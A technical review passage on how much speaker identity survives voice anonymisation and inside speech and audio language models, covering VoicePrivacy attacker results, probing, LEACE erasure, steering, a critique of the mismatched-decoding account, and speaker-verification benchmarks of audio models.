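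The organisers measure privacy by the equal error rate, so here a higher rate is better, up to an ideal of 50%. They assume the attacker has some recordings of the person and a copy of the anonymisation system. The attacker anonymises those recordings and averages their embeddings, then compares the average with the embedding of each anonymised recording from an unknown speaker. The attacker also runs the system on 104,014 recordings of 921 other people and trains an ECAPA-TDNN network on the output, using the names of the original speakers as labels. This training pushes the network to use any surviving trace of the original speaker, whether in the rhythm, the pronunciation or a fault of the synthesiser.

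### A fixed recogniser and a retrained one

The alternative is a fixed recogniser trained only on ordinary speech. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for both, covering several systems that anonymise speech while a person is still talking, including its own. The rates below use the 2024 rules.

| System | EER, fixed recogniser | EER, retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 47.55% | 14.57% |
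| Stream-Voice-Anon, one target voice | 47.19% | 15.92% |
| StreamVoiceAnon+ | 48.98% | 18.30% |
| DarkStream | 47.26% | 21.83% |
| LiveAnon | 48.75% | 32.28% |

Against the fixed recogniser alone, all five systems appear to hide the speaker almost perfectly and about equally well. With retraining, the error rate falls by 16 to 33 percentage points. TVTSyn's error rate falls from near chance to a level at which the attacker would be right about six times out of seven. StreamVoiceAnon+ is slightly ahead of LiveAnon against the fixed recogniser but far behind it after retraining.

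The test speakers were not in the retrained recogniser's training data, so it can't have memorised them. It must have learned a general way in which these systems preserve information about the original voice.

Attackers can do more than retrain an ECAPA-TDNN network. The organisers held a separate contest in which 11 teams tried to identify speakers behind seven anonymisation systems from the 2024 challenge. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks lowered the equal error rate by a further 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. For six of the seven systems, the winning attack took a speaker recognition network that already worked well on ordinary speech and adapted it to the anonymised recordings. The organisers concluded that the 2024 results had overestimated the best systems' privacy, although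 the strongest systems still kept the rate above 25%.

The 2026 edition uses a stronger recogniser from the start. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, combine WavLM-Large with ECAPA-TDNN and train the combination on about 9,000 hours of speech that other programs had converted from one voice to another. They then train it further on the output of the system under test. The plan lists these results for the four example systems in English:

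| System | EER | Word errors | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 3.91% | 1.84% | 71.06% |
| B2 (shifts the peaks of the spectrum) | 4.71% | 9.96% | 53.49% |
| B3 (resynthesises from phones, with altered pitch) | 16.85% | 4.31% | 35.24% |
| B4 (regenerates speech from discrete units) | 14.33% | 5.90% | 42.78% |
| B5 (keeps pitch, compresses content) | 21.28% | 4.44% | 38.25% |

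B2 makes a voice sound different but barely hinders the recogniser. The other three systems offer some protection, but they make emotion considerably harder to recognise. Guessing among the four emotion categories would score 25%. All four systems fall short of the challenge's 30% privacy level.

LiveAnon's error rate was 48.75% with the fixed recogniser of 2024 and 32.28% with the retrained one. Under the 2026 rules, Kim and colleagues measured 26.08% before the recogniser was adapted to LiveAnon and 17.99% after. The same system appears close to perfect or fairly weak, depending on the recogniser. The last two numbers aren't strictly comparable with the first two, because the 2026 test also includes pairs of a man and a woman, which make up about half of the different-speaker pairs. Including them would lower the error rate of an anonymiser that hid everything except gender from 50% to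 about a third, as with the earlier system that encodes only gender.

Small differences between systems also need caution, because reported results for the same system vary. Kim and colleagues obtained 18.55% for B5, compared with 21.28% in the evaluation plan, and their values for B3 and B4 were also one or two points lower. LiveAnon trails B5 by about half a point, which is less than these discrepancies.

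### Why one low score can't show that the information is gone

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which of two people is speaking, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. An anonymiser swaps the two numbers. A fixed recogniser that uses only the first number now has an equal error rate of 50%, because that number is random. A recogniser trained on the swapped embeddings learns to use the second number and makes no errors. The anonymiser has removed no information, since swapping the numbers back would restore the original embedding.

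An error rate therefore describes a recogniser and a set of recordings together. If the recordings contained no trace of the speaker, every recogniser would be at 50%. The reverse doesn't follow, because one recogniser at 50% may simply be looking in the wrong place. Tomashenko and colleagues accordingly define the privacy of a system by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves:

$$\text{EER}_{\text{true}} = \min_f\, \text{EER}(f) \;\le\; \text{EER}(f_{\text{tested}})$$

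Here $f$ stands for any possible recogniser. Each test gives an upper limit on the protection, which a better recogniser can only lower. A low error rate on a fair test is evidence that some information about the speaker remains, even if another recogniser later fails to detect it.

In the evaluation plan's multilingual track, which covers French, Spanish, English and German, one of the example systems, BM1, had an average equal error rate of 2.37%, compared with 5.54% for the original recordings. Processing a recording can't normally add information about who was speaking, so the most likely reason for the improvement is that training the recogniser on BM1's output made it better at using the information already there.

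Probing a model's internal vectors has the same limits. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on the content features that LiveAnon and Stream-Voice-Anon extract before they generate new speech. The probes identified the correct speaker among 40 candidates 28.75% of the time for LiveAnon and 32.50% for Stream-Voice-Anon, where chance is 2.5%. The retrained recogniser's error rate was twice as high for LiveAnon, which this small difference in probe accuracy would not have predicted. How much speaker information remains in the generated speech also depends on what the rest of the system does with those features.

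Using several measures reduces the risk of missing a leak. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applies this measure to speaker embeddings, pitch and phone embeddings from systems in the 2024 challenge. It reports leaks and weaknesses in particular systems that the equal error rate had missed. But even a clean result on every measure would not rule out leaks, because other recognisers would remain untested.

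Ruling out every recogniser requires an argument about how the system works. In the earlier projection example, $z$ and its neighbour became the same vector, so no classifier could tell them apart. A system that transcribed speech and read the transcript aloud in one fixed synthetic voice would come close to this, since only the words could differ between speakers. BM3, another example system in the multilingual track, is similar in that it uses an artificial voice and estimates pitch and timing from the transcript instead of copying them from the speaker. Its average equal error rate was 40.54%, but it got 21.97% of the words wrong, and emotion recognition fell to chance.

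Even BM3 reached only 22.69% in English, compared with about 46% in each of the other three languages. The artificial voices may have depended slightly on the original ones. The words could also have helped identify the speakers, because the recordings come from audiobooks, and someone reading a novel repeats its characters' names. One entry in the attacker contest had trained on text alone, though it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model.

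## Does a model use the speaker information that can be read from its layers?

Suppose a layer of the household assistant produces vectors with two coordinates:

$$z = (10a,\ 0.1b)$$

Here $a$ is 1 when the mother speaks and −1 when the father does, and $b$ is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The rest of the model multiplies the second coordinate by 30, so its output is $3b$.

The speaker coordinate has a variance of 100, which is 10,000 times the other coordinate's variance of 0.01. Two recordings of the same parent have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and a linear probe identifies the parent without error. But if the inspector sets the speaker coordinate to zero, the output stays the same, even though this removes 99.99% of the variance. Setting the other coordinate to zero removes only 0.01% of the variance but makes the output 0 for every recording.

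In a real model, researchers can delete the speaker information, replace it with another speaker's, or shift the vectors in a chosen direction, and see whether the output changes. All of these tests can give misleading results.

### Ablation

The simplest ablation projects the speaker direction out of the vectors, which sets every recording's value along that direction to zero. If one speaker's recordings normally have a value of 9 and another's have a value of 11, the output may change only because no recording normally produces a zero there. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates languages in a model, avoids this problem by setting the value to the average instead.

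Even the average can be a value that real speech never produces. Suppose the speakers sit at 10 and −10 and the next layer computes the absolute value, so the output is 10 for both. Ablation replaces both values with their average, 0, which changes the output to 0. The inspector would conclude that the model uses speaker information, although it treats the two speakers identically.

Ablation can also damage a model's general performance. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looks for a direction that makes speech recognisers reproduce errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts instead of writing what the speaker said. In four recognisers, removing this direction corrected 45% to 95% of the reproduced errors, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In a fifth, Higgs-Audio, a weak edit did almost nothing and a strong one raised the word error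 rate from 6% to 27%, so the researchers report no result for that model.

Removing a random direction is a useful control only if it changes the representation as much as removing the speaker direction does. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually holds very little of the variance, so removing it is a much smaller edit than removing a leading speaker direction.

If deleting speaker information doesn't change the output, the model may have a second copy of it. Suppose the model stores the speaker twice, as $(a, a)$, and responds whenever either number is positive. Deleting one copy doesn't change the response, even though the model depends on the speaker.

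### Erasure with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes a labelled property from a set of vectors while changing them as little as possible. It makes the average vector the same for every label, after which no linear classifier trained on those vectors can do better than ignoring them. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, give the formula as

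$$f(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. $P$ picks out the directions that vary with the label in the rescaled space, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a vector is $(a+n,\ n)$, where $a$ marks the speaker and $n$ marks whether the speech is loud, and the two are independent. The speakers' averages differ only in the first coordinate. Projecting out that direction leaves $(0, n)$, which removes both speaker and loudness from the first coordinate. LEACE leaves $(n, n)$, because it uses the second coordinate to determine how much of the first is loudness. A later layer can then still read loudness from the first coordinate, so we are less likely to mistake the effect of removing loudness for evidence that the model uses speaker information.

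LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to compute the erasure. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, computed the erasure on one set of recordings, trained the probe on another and tested it on a third. Under these conditions, LEACE left some readable information behind. For HuBERT, they tried five ways of finding a speaker subspace, and none captured the information about speakers who were absent from the set used to find the subspace.

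A concept may not have a single subspace. In tests on BERT, a text model, the directions used by an ordinary linear classifier and those found by LEACE each predicted gender as accurately as the full vectors did. But removing the classifier's directions left a lot of gender information behind, while removing LEACE's left almost none. An experimenter who deletes only the directions a probe uses may therefore leave another copy of the information that the model can still use.

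### Replacement and steering

Replacement gives a recording another person's speaker component and keeps the rest. If $P$ projects onto the speaker subspace, the edited vector for speaker A is

$$z' = z_A - P z_A + P z_B$$

In the absolute-value example, this changes 10 to −10, and the output correctly stays at 10. Real recordings produce these values along the speaker directions, but their combination with the rest of the vector may be new to the model. The replaced component can also contain another property that differs between the speakers' recordings, such as the microphone. As in ablation, a second copy of the speaker information can hide the effect.

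Activation patching replaces a model's whole internal state at one point with the state from another recording. It doesn't require estimating a speaker subspace, but it also transfers everything else that differs between the recordings, so both should contain the same words. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transcription*, patched in states from white noise instead. This can show that a component matters, but not which information in it matters.

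*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) runs an audio language model on the same prompt with the real audio and with silence, then adds the difference between the internal states to strengthen the influence of the audio. This difference includes both the voice and the words, so testing whether the model uses speaker information would require the difference between two voices saying the same thing.

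Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the vector. It shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does. Suppose the next layer outputs the amount by which the speaker coordinate exceeds 20, and 0 otherwise. Speakers at 10 and −10 both give 0, so the model doesn't distinguish them, and replacing one speaker's value with the other's changes nothing. But adding 15 to the first speaker's value raises it to 25 and the output to 5, an effect that no real recording would produce.

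### Erasing gender from speech recognisers

Krishnan and colleagues studied versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT trained to transcribe speech. They used LEACE to erase information about the speaker's gender from each layer's output before passing it to the next layer, then measured the percentage of words the models transcribed wrongly.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0, original | Gender erased | HuBERT, original | Gender erased |
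|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.07 | 2.90 |

The researchers describe the overall effect of erasing gender information as slight. The change was negligible for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. Erasing an unrelated property of similar size would show whether HuBERT relies on the gender information or whether this kind of edit harms its performance in general.

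The wav2vec 2.0 result doesn't clearly show that the model makes no use of gender information either. A linear probe found almost no gender information in the vectors after it had been erased, but once the next early layer had processed them, the probe could identify gender nearly as well as before the erasure. A nonlinear classifier showed that traces had survived, and the early layers turned these back into a form that a linear probe could detect. Only the last two layers failed to restore the information, so the model had some access to gender through much of its processing.

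In the last four layers, gender was readable mainly from the first and last frames of a recording, which often contain silence. This may explain why erasing gender from these layers harms transcription so little, since those frames contain few words. A probe on the average of all frames does not show where the gender information is.

### Where a speech generator gets the voice

A speech generator that imitates a recording must use information about the voice somewhere. *Decodability Is Not Controllability* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested which vectors carry that information to the output in VoxCPM2. This system feeds a reference recording and the text to be spoken through several networks, including one with eight layers, L0 to L7. A final component generates the sound using only the vector at the last position in the sequence.

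The researchers took 60 ordered pairs (A, B) from 30 speakers. For each pair, they computed the difference between the two speakers' vectors and added it to speaker A's vectors at the positions of the reference recording. They counted an edit as a success if the output moved towards speaker B and ended up closer to B than to A, as measured by ECAPA-TDNN.

| Edited layer | Probe accuracy | Gain in similarity to B | Successes |
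|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| L3 | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| L7 | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |

Editing at L7 did not change the sound, although a probe identified the speaker there slightly more accurately than at L0 or L3. In VoxCPM2, no layer after L7 passes information from the reference positions to the last position, so edits there cannot affect the sound. The failure of all 25 pairs tested at L5 is more informative, because two later layers could still have carried the edit forward.

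Random edits of the same size at L0 did not make the output more like B. Edits at right angles to the speaker difference didn't either, but they did make it less like A, so a drop in similarity to the original speaker would have been poor evidence of control. Listeners also compared the L0 outputs with a recording of B that the edit hadn't used, and preferred the speaker edit to the right-angled one in 72.3% of trials.

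At its normal strength, the method Zheng and colleagues call steering replaces A's vectors with B's. It adds the whole difference between B and A to A, which gives B apart from an adjustment for length. The result at L0 therefore shows that the system speaks in B's voice when it receives B's early vectors. It doesn't isolate a speaker direction from everything else in B's recording.

The researchers also edited the vector at the last position, which does reach the sound generator. At L7, a probe identified the speaker from this vector with 93.3% accuracy, but only 7 of the 60 edits succeeded, and word errors rose by about ten percentage points. The comparison with the main experiment is not entirely fair because, to keep the total size of the edits equal, the researchers concentrated in one vector a change that the main experiment spread over the whole reference recording. If the recording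 had 100 positions, the single vector would have moved about ten times as far as each vector in the main experiment.

A second generator, dots.tts, gives its sound-generating component an x-vector of the speaker directly. Switching off that input reduced the output's similarity to the speaker from 0.849 to 0.006, so the voice evidently depends heavily on the x-vector. Editing the main network never moved the voice towards B, but at L0 it made the speech much harder to recognise. The word error rate was 47.5%, compared with 10.7% for orthogonal edits. Replacing A's x-vector with B's would be a better test than removing it, because it would show whether the voice changes to match B or merely breaks down without an x-vector.

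### Intonation and emotion in audio language models

Experiments on audio language models have mostly edited properties other than speaker identity. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) studied intonation and emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. In its recordings, the same person says the same or nearly the same words both as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions.

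Researchers read a model's internal vectors with a logit lens, which takes the matrix that turns the model's last vector into word scores and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. At the position where the answer begins, the lens distinguished the categories well in eight of eleven combinations of model and dataset. In those eight, a recording from the right category scored higher than one from another category at least 81% of the time.

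The models' answers reflected less information than could be read from their layers. For questions and statements, the researchers measured how much a written note about the intonation improved the answers over a transcript alone. Three models got 30% to 36% of that improvement from the audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio got none because it answered "statement" for every clip, even though a linear probe could separate questions from statements perfectly.

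A fixed preference for one answer can produce this pattern. Suppose the model's score for "question" minus its score for "statement" is −1 for every clip of a question and −3 for every clip of a statement. The difference separates the two kinds of clip perfectly, but the model always answers "statement" because the difference is always negative. Adding 2 to the difference would make it +1 for questions and −1 for statements, and every answer would be right.

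Peng and Nuchged then added the average difference between two categories to the vector at the answer position. This moved the answer scores in the expected direction in all 18 cases. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model labelled angry rose from 36.6% to 100%. Patching in the state from a matched recording also worked in both directions.

These edits show that the vectors can change the answer, but the logit lens had already made that likely. If angry clips give the word "angry" a higher score through the model's output matrix, adding the average difference late in the network should raise that score almost automatically. The edits also made the model answer "angry" for some neutral clips. The researchers acknowledge that the edits biased the answer rather than helping the model distinguish the clips.

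Glazer and colleagues found a smaller gap for speaker gender. A linear probe on the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, identified gender correctly 94.6% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, which is built on that encoder, answered correctly 87.8% of the time when asked. Guessing would give about 50%, so Qwen2-Audio's answers depend on something related to gender. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as frozen, but *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* reports that the model's developers trained it further. If they did, the probe measured a slightly different network from the one that gave the answers.

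### The mismatched-decoder account

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) gives a general reason why audio language models might not use speaker information. In communication theory, a decoder recovers a message from a signal, and a mismatched decoder is one designed for a different kind of signal. On this account, a language model trained mostly on text is a mismatched decoder for speech. It can use variation that resembles the variation in text, but other variation, including much of the variation in voice, acts as noise.

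Billa tested two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, along with three image models. He trained linear probes to identify the speaker from the outputs of the encoder and adapter and from two layers of the language model. The recordings came from 40 LibriSpeech readers and from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech acted by 91 people.

| Model and recordings | Encoder | Adapter | Layer 16 | Last layer | Chance |
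|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, LibriSpeech | 72.1% | 60.5% | 62.8% | 55.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, LibriSpeech | 98.0% | 96.1% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 2.5% |
| Ultravox, CREMA-D | 50.8% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 88.0% | 81.6% | 72.5% | 55.6% | 1.1% |

On LibriSpeech, a probe can still identify the speaker from Ultravox's last layer at 22 times the chance rate. Between the adapter and the last layer, probe accuracy for words nearly doubled in both models, while accuracy for speakers fell.

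Billa next looked for directions along which speech varies but text doesn't. He ran principal component analysis on the adapter's output and, for each direction $u_k$ with speech variance $\lambda_k$, computed

$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_T\, u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of text vectors, so the numerator is the text variance along $u_k$. A direction with a speech variance of 100 and a text variance of 1 gets 0.01. He called directions below 0.5 modality-specific and the others text-aligned. He then removed each kind and measured the change in the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability.

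| Model | Directions removed | Share of variance | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 modality-specific | 97.6% | −0.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 text-aligned | 1.8% | +1.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 random | 0.1% | +0.2% |
| Ultravox | 11 modality-specific | 63.6% | −1.4% |
| Ultravox | 11 text-aligned | 29.4% | −0.3% |
| Ultravox | 11 random | 2.8% | +0.3% |

Qwen2-Audio behaves much like the opening example. Removing the five directions that hold nearly all the variance makes next-token prediction very slightly better, while removing five others with less than a fiftieth of the variance makes it worse.

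Billa trained Ultravox's language model to name the emotion in CREMA-D clips, leaving the encoder and adapter unchanged. Its accuracy at choosing among six emotions rose from 17.3%, about chance, to 61.8%. A probe on the last layer identified the emotion 55.7% of the time before this training and 63.2% afterwards. Billa concludes that the training objective determines which information a model can use.

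### The main inequality

The theory measures usable information by the generalised mutual information (GMI), the most that a decoder with a fixed way of scoring answers can extract. It compares how well the decoder scores the correct token given the actual vector with how well it scores that token given other vectors. The main inequality limits how far this quantity can differ between speech and text:

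$$\left|\text{GMI}_{\text{speech}} - \text{GMI}_{\text{text}}\right| \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\; \mathbb{E}[W_1]$$

$L$ is the most that a token's log-probability can change when the vector moves by one unit. $D$ is the largest distance between any two vectors that occur in practice. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between speech vectors and text vectors for the same prompt and next token. If speech vectors are close to text vectors and the decoder isn't very sensitive, the model must extract nearly as much from speech as from text.

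The inequality gives no useful limit for either speech model. For Ultravox on LibriSpeech, Billa estimates $L$ at 9.08, $D$ at 10.3 and $L$ times $W_1$ at 162. These values make the right side about $10^{43}$, but the difference on the left can't exceed about 12, the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Qwen2-Audio, the right side is about $10^{27}$. A tighter version replaces the first factor with a number between about 20 and 1,100. Even a factor of 20 would give a limit of about 380 for Qwen2-Audio and over 3,000 for Ultravox.

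The limit can't predict a collapse, although Billa says it correctly does, because it is an upper limit on the loss of information. A very high limit is compatible with no loss at all, and Billa acknowledges that this one is too loose to be informative for speech.

The printed definition of the GMI also has an error. For a given prompt and next token, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Z)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\ell(Z')}\right]$$

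where $\ell$ is the log-probability of the correct token, and $Z$ and $Z'$ come from the same distribution. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so this is never positive. If two equally common vectors give the correct token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the result is −0.92 + 0.69 = −0.23. The standard definition draws the alternative vectors without fixing the next token, so they include vectors that belong to other tokens. A limit of the same form should still hold with that correction, but it would be no tighter.

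### How well the measurements fit

Billa also uses the product of $L$ and $W_1$ to rank models by how much information they lose. The product is 162 for Ultravox and 19.1 for Qwen2-Audio, so Ultravox should lose more. But in the paper's tables, speaker accuracy on LibriSpeech falls between the adapter and the last layer by 8% of its value in Ultravox and 39% in Qwen2-Audio, so the ranking is the wrong way round for the two speech models. The paper's text attributes the 39% to Ultravox instead.

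The theory also has trouble explaining why some kinds of information weaken more than others. Billa checked whether kinds with more modality-specific variance weakened more in Ultravox, and they didn't. In Qwen2-Audio, probe accuracy for emotion was 87.4% at the adapter and 87.7% at the last layer, while accuracy for speakers fell from 81.6% to 55.6% on the same clips. That could fit the emphasis on training objectives if Qwen2-Audio's developers trained it on questions about emotion but not about speakers, but they haven't published the training data.

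The ablation results support the account more in Qwen2-Audio than in Ultravox, because removing text-aligned directions with 29.4% of the variance also lowered the loss in Ultravox. The random directions hold too little variance to be a strong control in either model. Billa also didn't probe for the speaker after removing the modality-specific directions. A tiny share of the variance can identify a speaker perfectly, so the remaining 2.4% of Qwen2-Audio's adapter variance might still do so.

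The loss measures next-token prediction, and most next tokens don't depend on who is speaking. A good transcription model, for example, should output the same words whoever says them. Even if the removed directions contained all the speaker information, an unchanged loss would show only that the model didn't need that information to predict those tokens. The model could still need it to answer a question about the speaker.

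The emotion training is the best evidence in the paper that a model can fail to use what a probe can read. Before the training, Ultravox answered "neutral" to most clips, while the probe identified the emotion more than half the time. However, Billa doesn't report keeping the actors in the training and test clips separate, so accuracy may be below 61.8% for new voices. He also says that training on a text objective brings no such improvement, but he gives no figures, so the gain might come partly from practice at the answer format, which required one of six words in a fixed layout.

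The speaker probe's accuracy was 13.7% before this training and 13.5% after. Billa describes this as chance, but CREMA-D has 91 speakers (see the appendix), so chance is about 1.1% and the probe was right about twelve times as often. The training left a modest amount of readable speaker information almost unchanged. It is unknown whether the model could have learned to use this information, because Billa didn't train it on a task about speakers.

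### Rival explanations and how to test them

Billa averaged the vectors over all positions in the sequence, and averaging over the audio positions alone gave similar results. In this kind of language model, information from earlier positions reaches later ones only through the layers below the last, so the last layer's output at an audio position can't influence the answer, however the model was trained. The figure of 22 times chance may therefore be like the 97% at L7 of VoxCPM2, where the information was past the last point at which anything could use it. Probing and editing the vector where the answer begins would avoid this problem.

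**Loss in the adapter.** On CREMA-D, Ultravox's speaker accuracy fell from 50.8% to 19.6% in the adapter, and by only another 5.9 points in the language model. Most of the readable speaker information was therefore lost before it reached the language model, the supposedly mismatched decoder. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* found that adapters in two Whisper-based models often produce vectors close to those of words with the right meaning, but lose detail about the sounds. If the adapter causes the loss, training it to preserve speaker information should improve answers about speakers even with the language model frozen. This explanation fits Qwen2-Audio much less well, because its adapter keeps most of the speaker information and the language model loses it.

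The logit-lens results of Peng and Nuchged do not fit easily with Billa's account, because intonation and emotion could be decoded with a model's own output matrix, which was designed for words. The information had reached the right place in a usable form, but other influences on the answer outweighed it. Ultravox's tendency to answer "neutral" might have the same cause. To test for such a preference for certain answers, an experimenter could subtract each answer's average score, computed on separate clips, and see whether accuracy rises towards the probe's 55.7% without any training.

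Under the mismatched decoding account, by contrast, the language model has to learn to use the voice. To test this, an experimenter could train three copies of Ultravox's language model on the same pairs of recordings for the same number of steps. The first would be trained to say whether the two speakers are the same person, the second to transcribe the recordings, and the third to answer the speaker question with shuffled labels. The account would have much better support if only the first copy improved at the speaker question on new speakers, and correcting for answer preferences in the original model didn't produce the same gain.

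An experimenter could test whether a trained model's answers depend on the voice by taking two recordings with the same words and microphone and swapping only their speaker components in an early layer. If a household assistant uses the voice to decide whether to answer a question about the mother's medical test, the swap should make it refuse the mother and answer a stranger. An equally large swap in unrelated directions should leave both replies unchanged.

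## Can audio language models tell speakers apart in what they say and do?

The simplest way to test whether an audio language model can tell two voices apart is to play it two recordings and ask whether the speaker is the same. But the model answers in words, and calculating an equal error rate requires a numerical score for each pair.

### Turning an answer into a score

Thebaud and colleagues use two methods. The first works even for commercial models that return only text. They prompt the model for a description of each speaker's gender, accent, tone and speaking rate, a decision on whether the speakers are the same, and a confidence from 0 (certainly different) to 100 (certainly the same), which they use as the score.

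The second method requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next words. If $p_{\text{Yes}}$ and $p_{\text{No}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers after the model has received both recordings and the question, the score is

$$s = \log\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}}$$

which is positive when Yes is the more likely answer.

If a model gives Yes a probability of 0.9 for a same-speaker pair and 0.7 for a different-speaker pair, and gives No the rest, the log-odds scores are 2.2 and 0.85. The model answers Yes both times, but the scores still rank the pairs correctly. The equal error rate measures that ranking, while accuracy measures the answers a user would get.

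A model's log ratios can separate speakers much better than its answers do. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio answered Yes to every pair in VoxCeleb1's original test list, yet its log ratios gave an equal error rate of 33.4%. Moving the threshold would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 67% without any training. Kimi-Audio, another open model, had an equal error rate of 62.3%, so its scores tended to be higher for pairs from different speakers than for pairs from the same speaker. Reversing the scores would lower the rate to 37.7%.

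### Error rates on VoxCeleb

Thebaud and colleagues used the stated-confidence method to test six models on VoxCeleb1's three standard lists of pairs. The hard list contains no mixed-gender pairs. The last column shows how often a model failed to give a usable answer.

| Model | Original: EER | Extended: EER | Hard: EER | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.62% | 21.88% | 38.91% | 0.05% |
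| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32.90% | 31.00% | 31.51% | 76.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15% | 37.09% | 47.55% | 16.56% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.01% | 34.83% | 45.43% | 0.68% |
| Kimi-Audio | 43.58% | 43.02% | 43.93% | 16.12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | 45.64% | 44.26% | 0.38% |
| ECAPA-TDNN (cosine) | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.96% | – |

GPT-4o audio did best on the original list but much worse on the hard one, so gender probably accounts for a good part of its success. It still scored above 50% on the hard list, which is what a system that encodes only gender would get. The remaining advantage could come from accent or pitch as easily as from anything particular to the individual.

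These rates may understate what the models can distinguish, because no model used more than 16 of the 101 possible confidence scores and many pairs therefore tied. The researchers left failed answers out of the calculation, so Audio Flamingo 3's rate covers less than a quarter of the pairs. That rate could be too low if the model failed more often on difficult pairs.

A model's stated confidence can fail to reflect other information in the same answer. Gemini 3 Flash named the speaker's gender correctly about 92% of the time. If half of the different-speaker pairs in the original list are of mixed gender and the model's gender errors are independent, comparing its two gender labels alone would give an equal error rate of about 37%, lower than the 45% from its confidence scores.

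The wording and layout of the question matter too. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, tried four ways of presenting a pair of recordings to three open models. Joining the recordings with a second of silence between them and asking how many people were speaking usually worked best. On VoxCeleb pairs chosen so that gender would not help, this raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy from 64.0% to 70.2%. Its accuracy was only 52.7% when the recording device varied, and all three models were close to 50% when the two recordings played at the same time.

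Kimi-Audio's difficulty was specific to voices. In a separate test on LibriSpeech, it judged whether two recordings had the same speaker and whether one of them matched a written sentence. It was right about the sentence 89.6% of the time and about the speaker 62.1%.

### Adding a speaker embedding

Thebaud and colleagues then gave TinyLLaMA, a text model with 1.1 billion parameters, the output of ECAPA-TDNN, a network that separates speakers well. A single linear layer converted each recording's ECAPA-TDNN embedding into the format of TinyLLaMA's word vectors. In the main version, they trained this layer together with low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The system learned to answer Yes or No, and the log ratio gave the score.

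| Language model and training | Original: EER | Hard: EER |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA with adapters | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| TinyLLaMA frozen | 5.48% | 6.60% |
| TinyLLaMA with adapters, 600 training speakers | 3.57% | 3.44% |
| TinyLLaMA frozen, 600 training speakers | 27.01% | 28.55% |
| Ministral3 with adapters | 14.76% | 21.04% |

The version with TinyLLaMA's weights frozen is the most informative. The linear layer converts each embedding separately, so TinyLLaMA itself has to compare the two speakers, and it had an error rate of 5.48%. A model trained only on text can evidently compare two voices if it receives them in a suitable form. Ordinary audio language models may therefore do badly because their audio vectors don't represent the speaker in such a form.

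Access to speaker information isn't always enough to tell speakers apart. Ministral3, a larger language model, received the same embeddings and had an error rate of 14.76%, which the researchers couldn't explain. Part of the difference between these systems and the six commercial and open models may come from the scoring, because log ratios are much finer-grained than stated confidences.

### Judging voices and comparing them

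To say whether two recordings are of the same speaker, a model must decide how alike they need to sound, which it doesn't have to do when choosing the best match from several candidates. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models both kinds of task. They took five lines by one speaker from each of 606 dialogues and made three versions of each set: one unaltered, one with a line converted to a voice of the opposite gender, and one with a line converted to a similar voice. The models also heard a reference recording of the speaker.

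In the first task, the models judged whether all five lines were in the same voice. In the second, they chose which of three candidates best matched the speaker.

| Model | Accepts unaltered version | Notices gender switch | Notices similar voice | Chooses best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 45.5% | 12.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 29.9% | 14.0% | 60.4% |
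| GPT-4o audio | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 40.7% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 36.0% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 99.2% |

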